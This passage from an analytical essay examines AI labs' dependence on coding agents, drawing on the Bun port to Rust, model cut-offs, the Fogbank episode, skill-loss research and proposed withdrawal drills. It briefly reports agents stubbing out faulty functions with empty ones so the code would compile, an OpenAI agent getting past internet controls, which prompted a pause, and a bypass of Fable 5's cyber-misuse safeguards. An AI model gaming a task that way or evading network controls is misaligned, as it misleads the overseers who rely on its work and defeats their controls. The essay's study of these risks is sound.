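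The port also had Bun's original author in charge. Sumner had started the first version of Bun with a similar translation from another language, and that experience led him to have the agents translate everything at once. He spent most of the 11 days reading their output. Early on, agents ran version-control commands that interfered with one another's work. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, some replaced faulty functions with empty ones. He noticed both problems and changed the instructions. As in OpenAI's experiment with no hand-written code, nobody tried the work without the people who had made the decisions.

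He also wanted the team to be able to maintain the result, so he had Claude keep the old structure, including many of the names and comments. According to Sumner, anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust code. The engineers' understanding of the old code therefore remained useful after agents had rewritten every line. That may change as the team gradually rewrites the code in a style more natural to Rust.

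### What the tests missed

The port introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, one kind of check in Zig also runs the code written inside it, but the Rust equivalent is removed, along with that code, from the version users receive. As a result, Bun stopped adding one file to the list it uses to refresh a web page during development. The fault didn't appear in the version programmers use for testing.

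Another fault came from a placeholder. The original program set aside space for long file names in blocks of 2,048, but an agent wrote 64, meaning to correct it later. This cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The lower limit also exposed a counting mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code, where the larger blocks had kept it from being triggered.

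The new version has nevertheless been in heavy use. Sumner writes that Claude Code has run on it since a 17 June release and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison searched his copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a then-unreleased Bun, which supports the claim that Claude Code runs on the new version.

Few training clusters have anything like Bun's tests. A programmer can run those tests thousands of times on rented machines, but the only complete test of whether a network will survive a month-long training job is to run the whole network under that job for a month. A lab could rebuild its job-launching software in this way, but it would still have to find out which machines lose data under load.

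A fault that stops the machines running a lab's models may also stop the agents that would normally repair it. Anthropic can reduce this risk because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer its models on their cloud services, but an unreleased model is less likely to have a copy elsewhere.

### Changing to a different or weaker agent

A lab can easily reuse its instruction files with another agent. If it stopped using Codex, another agent could read the same AGENTS.md that day. Skills are almost as easy to reuse, although some include scripts that rely on one product's tools.

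Memories are harder to move. The note about machine 14-07 is in a folder on one engineer's computer, so a new agent would get it only if somebody knew to look there. Anthropic hosts the shared stores in Claude Managed Agents, so a customer that lost its account would need to have copied its store beforehand. The vendor's software also controls which notes the agent loads and when they are reorganised, and a new agent would receive the notes without that software. Codex's encrypted messages to its subagents would be no use to another company's agent.

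Losing access to agents is a bigger problem for a company that rents them than for OpenAI or Anthropic. If Anthropic withdrew one of its models, the model's memory stores and instruction files would remain, and an older Claude model could use them.

A new agent may respond differently to the same text. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code usually reported conflicts between the file and the code, and Codex almost never did. In *Precedent or Intent?*, a code example without a written rule was enough to get GPT-6 Sol to follow a convention, but usually not Sonnet 4.6. A team that had worked only with GPT-6 Sol might never have written the convention down, and would discover the omission only after switching agents.

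Good files help a weaker agent but don't make it equal to a stronger one. The weakest model that Gloaguen and colleagues tested gained the most from developers' instruction files, but it still solved far fewer tasks than the strongest did without them. Nobody has reported trying the Bun port with an older model, although its code and tests would make that fairly easy to set up.

### Two threatened cut-offs and how they ended

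Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using them. The government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this justified the order, but the company complied. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

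The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Customers could use all of Anthropic's other models throughout, including Opus 4.8. They had had Fable 5 for only three days before the suspension, so few could have come to depend on it. But the suspension shows that a company can lose access to a model within hours for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

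Cursor, a widely used programming tool, had much more notice. SpaceX bought it in August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November and would give it no new ones in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that OpenAI did this because it was not confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and that 76 days was the longest notice the contract allowed. Customers in this position have little legal protection in Europe. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that the European Union's rules on switching cloud services protect only customers who choose to leave a provider.

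The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds newer ones. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) mentions stronger protections on how people may use the models. Neither company has disclosed the financial terms.

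So neither event tested what happens when a company loses an agent it has relied on for years. Cursor's users could also have switched to another company's model. Someone who switched in the autumn, expecting the cut-off, would know which instructions the new model followed and which memories it lacked, but nobody seems to have published a comparison.

### Fogbank

A lab without agents would have to rely on its staff and whatever they could read. The United States tried to recover a lost process in this way when it needed a secret material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by submarines. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had last made Fogbank in the 1980s. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the agency in charge had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew how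 to make the material had retired or left. The difficulties added $69 million to the cost of the programme and delayed it by at least a year.

According to an article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* the same year, staff reconstructed the process from the surviving records and built a new plant, but the material did not come out right. After a long investigation, they found that the material's quality depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, and that the modern way of purifying that ingredient removed it. The original makers hadn't known that the impurity mattered.

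Better record-keeping in the 1980s would have saved a lot of time, but the makers of Fogbank would not have written down an impurity they thought irrelevant. Rehiring them would not have helped with this either, because they never knew the impurity mattered. The new team had to discover that by experiment.

AI systems can also depend on conditions nobody has noticed. The workaround that Anthropic's engineers removed in 2025 had been hiding a deeper bug, just as the larger blocks in Bun had hidden the counting mistake.

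But an AI lab has records that the Oak Ridge plant lacked. Suppose that training jobs ran smoothly for a year only because an old network driver had a slightly longer timeout for slow cards than the new one. If every job prints its driver version when it starts, the run logs contain that version even though nobody thought it important. An engineer could compare a good run from last year with a bad one from this week and see the difference. She might also reinstall the old driver and try again within the hour, whereas the Fogbank team had to make another batch. A saved copy of an old machine's disk would preserve the driver and all the other software on it, including any that nobody had thought about.

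However, logs contain only what a program measured. Nobody at Oak Ridge was tracking the impurity, and few clusters record how firmly a technician pushes in a cable. The lab must also have kept last year's logs.

### Forgetting how to design and how to build

After interviewing designers at the American nuclear weapons laboratories, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that the knowledge of how to design these weapons could disappear. The designers' elaborate computer programs could not predict everything about an explosion from basic physics, so a designer had to judge how far to trust the results. New designers acquired this judgement over years, by working with experienced colleagues and comparing their own predictions with nuclear tests. If design and testing stopped for long enough, the people with this judgement would retire without successors. A later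 government would still have the documents, but MacKenzie and Spinardi thought its scientists would in effect have to invent the weapons again.

"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" argues that designing a nuclear weapon takes know-how that documents don't capture, so the ability could be lost if people stopped practising it. The paper supports this with the history of earlier bomb programmes. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of an American bomb from spies, and Britain had scientists who had worked on the American project, but both still needed years of further work. Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" similarly argues that a program can't be revived from its documents alone.

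Engineers learn to judge a training cluster in much the same way, by guessing at a cause and finding out whether they were right. If agents make all the diagnoses, junior engineers will get little of this practice. But a lab can practise more freely than a weapons designer, because no treaty stops it from unplugging a machine to see what happens. It can also hire from outside, since much of the software on its clusters is public and engineers move between AI companies. MacKenzie and Spinardi's prediction is also untested, because no country has given up its nuclear weapons and later tried to build them again.

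The economist Lanier Benkard measured forgetting directly. In a study published in 2000, he used records of the labour that went into each Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a large passenger aircraft. Factories normally need less labour per aircraft as they gain experience. When Lockheed's output fell in the 1970s, the labour per aircraft went up again. Benkard explained this with a model in which experience fades:

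*E*ₜ₊₁ = *δE*ₜ + *q*ₜ

Here *E*ₜ is the factory's stock of experience in month *t*, *q*ₜ is the number of aircraft it builds that month, and *δ* is the share of experience that lasts until the next month. He estimated *δ* at about 0.96. If the factory built nothing for a year, it would keep 0.96¹² of its experience, or about 61%.

Researchers disagree about how typical this is. In 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated that American shipyards lost knowledge much faster during the Second World War. Peter Thompson reanalysed those shipyards in 2007 and found a much lower rate of loss. All these studies infer forgetting from labour and output, so they don't show what any worker could remember.

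Benkard's rate would be misleading for an AI lab in any case. Lockheed lost experience largely through layoffs and staff turnover, and its workers repeated the same manual tasks on every aircraft. An engineer whose agent diagnoses the stalls is still employed and still sees some of the results, so she might lose skill more slowly than Lockheed did. But what she remembers might be less useful when she returns to the work, because the cluster will have changed, whereas the TriStar stayed largely the same. The Lockheed case is still relevant because it shows that an organisation can lose skill while its factory and drawings remain, and that the loss can be large within a year.

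### When the labs restricted their own agents

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training, which Fortune (2026) describes as the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development because of safety concerns. The pause provides little evidence about dependence on agents, because staff can go on using the agents they already have while training is paused.

The September pause went further. It covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models and also "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference means running a model, and agents need tools to run commands or open files. Taken literally, the pause would have withdrawn the best agents from OpenAI's own engineers until the company had closed the gap in its network controls and done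 further security tests.

OpenAI's staff had already reorganised some of their work around agents. Fortune (2026), summarising OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that several internal teams had stopped holding office hours, when researchers could bring them problems, because agents now handled much of the troubleshooting. OpenAI published this on 6 September, less than three weeks before the pause. Researchers who lost their best agents would have had to use weaker ones or go back to asking these teams. It would be useful to know whether any team restarted its office hours.

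OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any account of how its staff coped during the pause. It applied only to the company's "most capable models", so staff may have kept using slightly older ones and noticed little difference. People were also still involved in much of the longer work. Fortune reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Some interventions may have required a real diagnosis, and others only an approval.

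Anthropic's suspension in June might have been a better test because, according to its statement and Fortune (2026), the order also covered its own foreign employees. Some staff had used the model for much longer than customers had. Sumner was already translating Bun with it at the start of May. Anthropic doesn't say how the affected employees worked during those 19 days, or whether American employees kept their access. All its other models remained available, so here too people probably switched to an older model instead of working by hand.

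If American staff did keep their access, Anthropic could compare how quickly the two groups fixed similar faults before and during the suspension. The comparison would be rough, since some employees were busy with the dispute. Neither company reported a serious failure, but that is less informative than even a rough comparison, because a lab can get through a few weeks by postponing difficult repairs.

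### What a withdrawal drill would test

A lab could find out more by taking agents away on purpose. Google has run yearly disaster drills since 2006, according to a 2012 article by Kripa Krishnan, who managed them. Teams practise coping with the loss of a data centre or of contact with colleagues at headquarters. A lab could run similar drills with its agents, withdrawing only its best model in one, substituting another company's agent in a second and turning off every agent in a third.

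Research on pilots suggests which skills engineers might lose by relying on agents. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues published an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft fairly well by hand, even though they seldom did so at work. They had more trouble with mental tasks usually left to automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Engineers might likewise remember the commands for restarting a job but be out of practice at working out why it stopped.

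The drill should therefore include faults that people have to diagnose, at least one of which nobody at the lab has seen before. In the invented stall, the experienced engineer could have found the faulty card without an agent, using two test commands. A colleague who had always left stalls to the agent might have followed the error message to a healthy machine. So the lab should choose participants from whoever is on duty and make its usual expert unavailable for some exercises.

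Participants should have the instruction files, memories and logs, so that the drill also tests whether people can use them. A log of several million tokens might contain the answer but be useless to someone who has to find it without an agent. The lab should record how long each repair took, whether the person could explain the cause afterwards, and every fact they had to get from a colleague, because those are the facts to document next.

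A lab would need repeated drills to tell whether its staff are forgetting. If it gave the same engineers comparable faults every three months, it could estimate its own version of Benkard's *δ*. The drills would also give people practice, so some engineers would need to skip a few rounds for comparison. The drills would take up expensive staff and machine time, and a small test cluster will miss faults that appear only on thousands of machines.

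Testing whether the lab could rebuild its systems needs a separate exercise. The lab could give a team empty machines, the repository and the archived records, and ask it to get a small cluster running. The team would then repeat a short training job from the previous year and compare the new graph of the model's errors with the old one. If the two graphs differed by more than repeated runs usually do, the old cluster must have had something that the new one lacked. The team could look for it by restoring old versions and settings one at a time, as Claude did with the crashing jobs at Anthropic.
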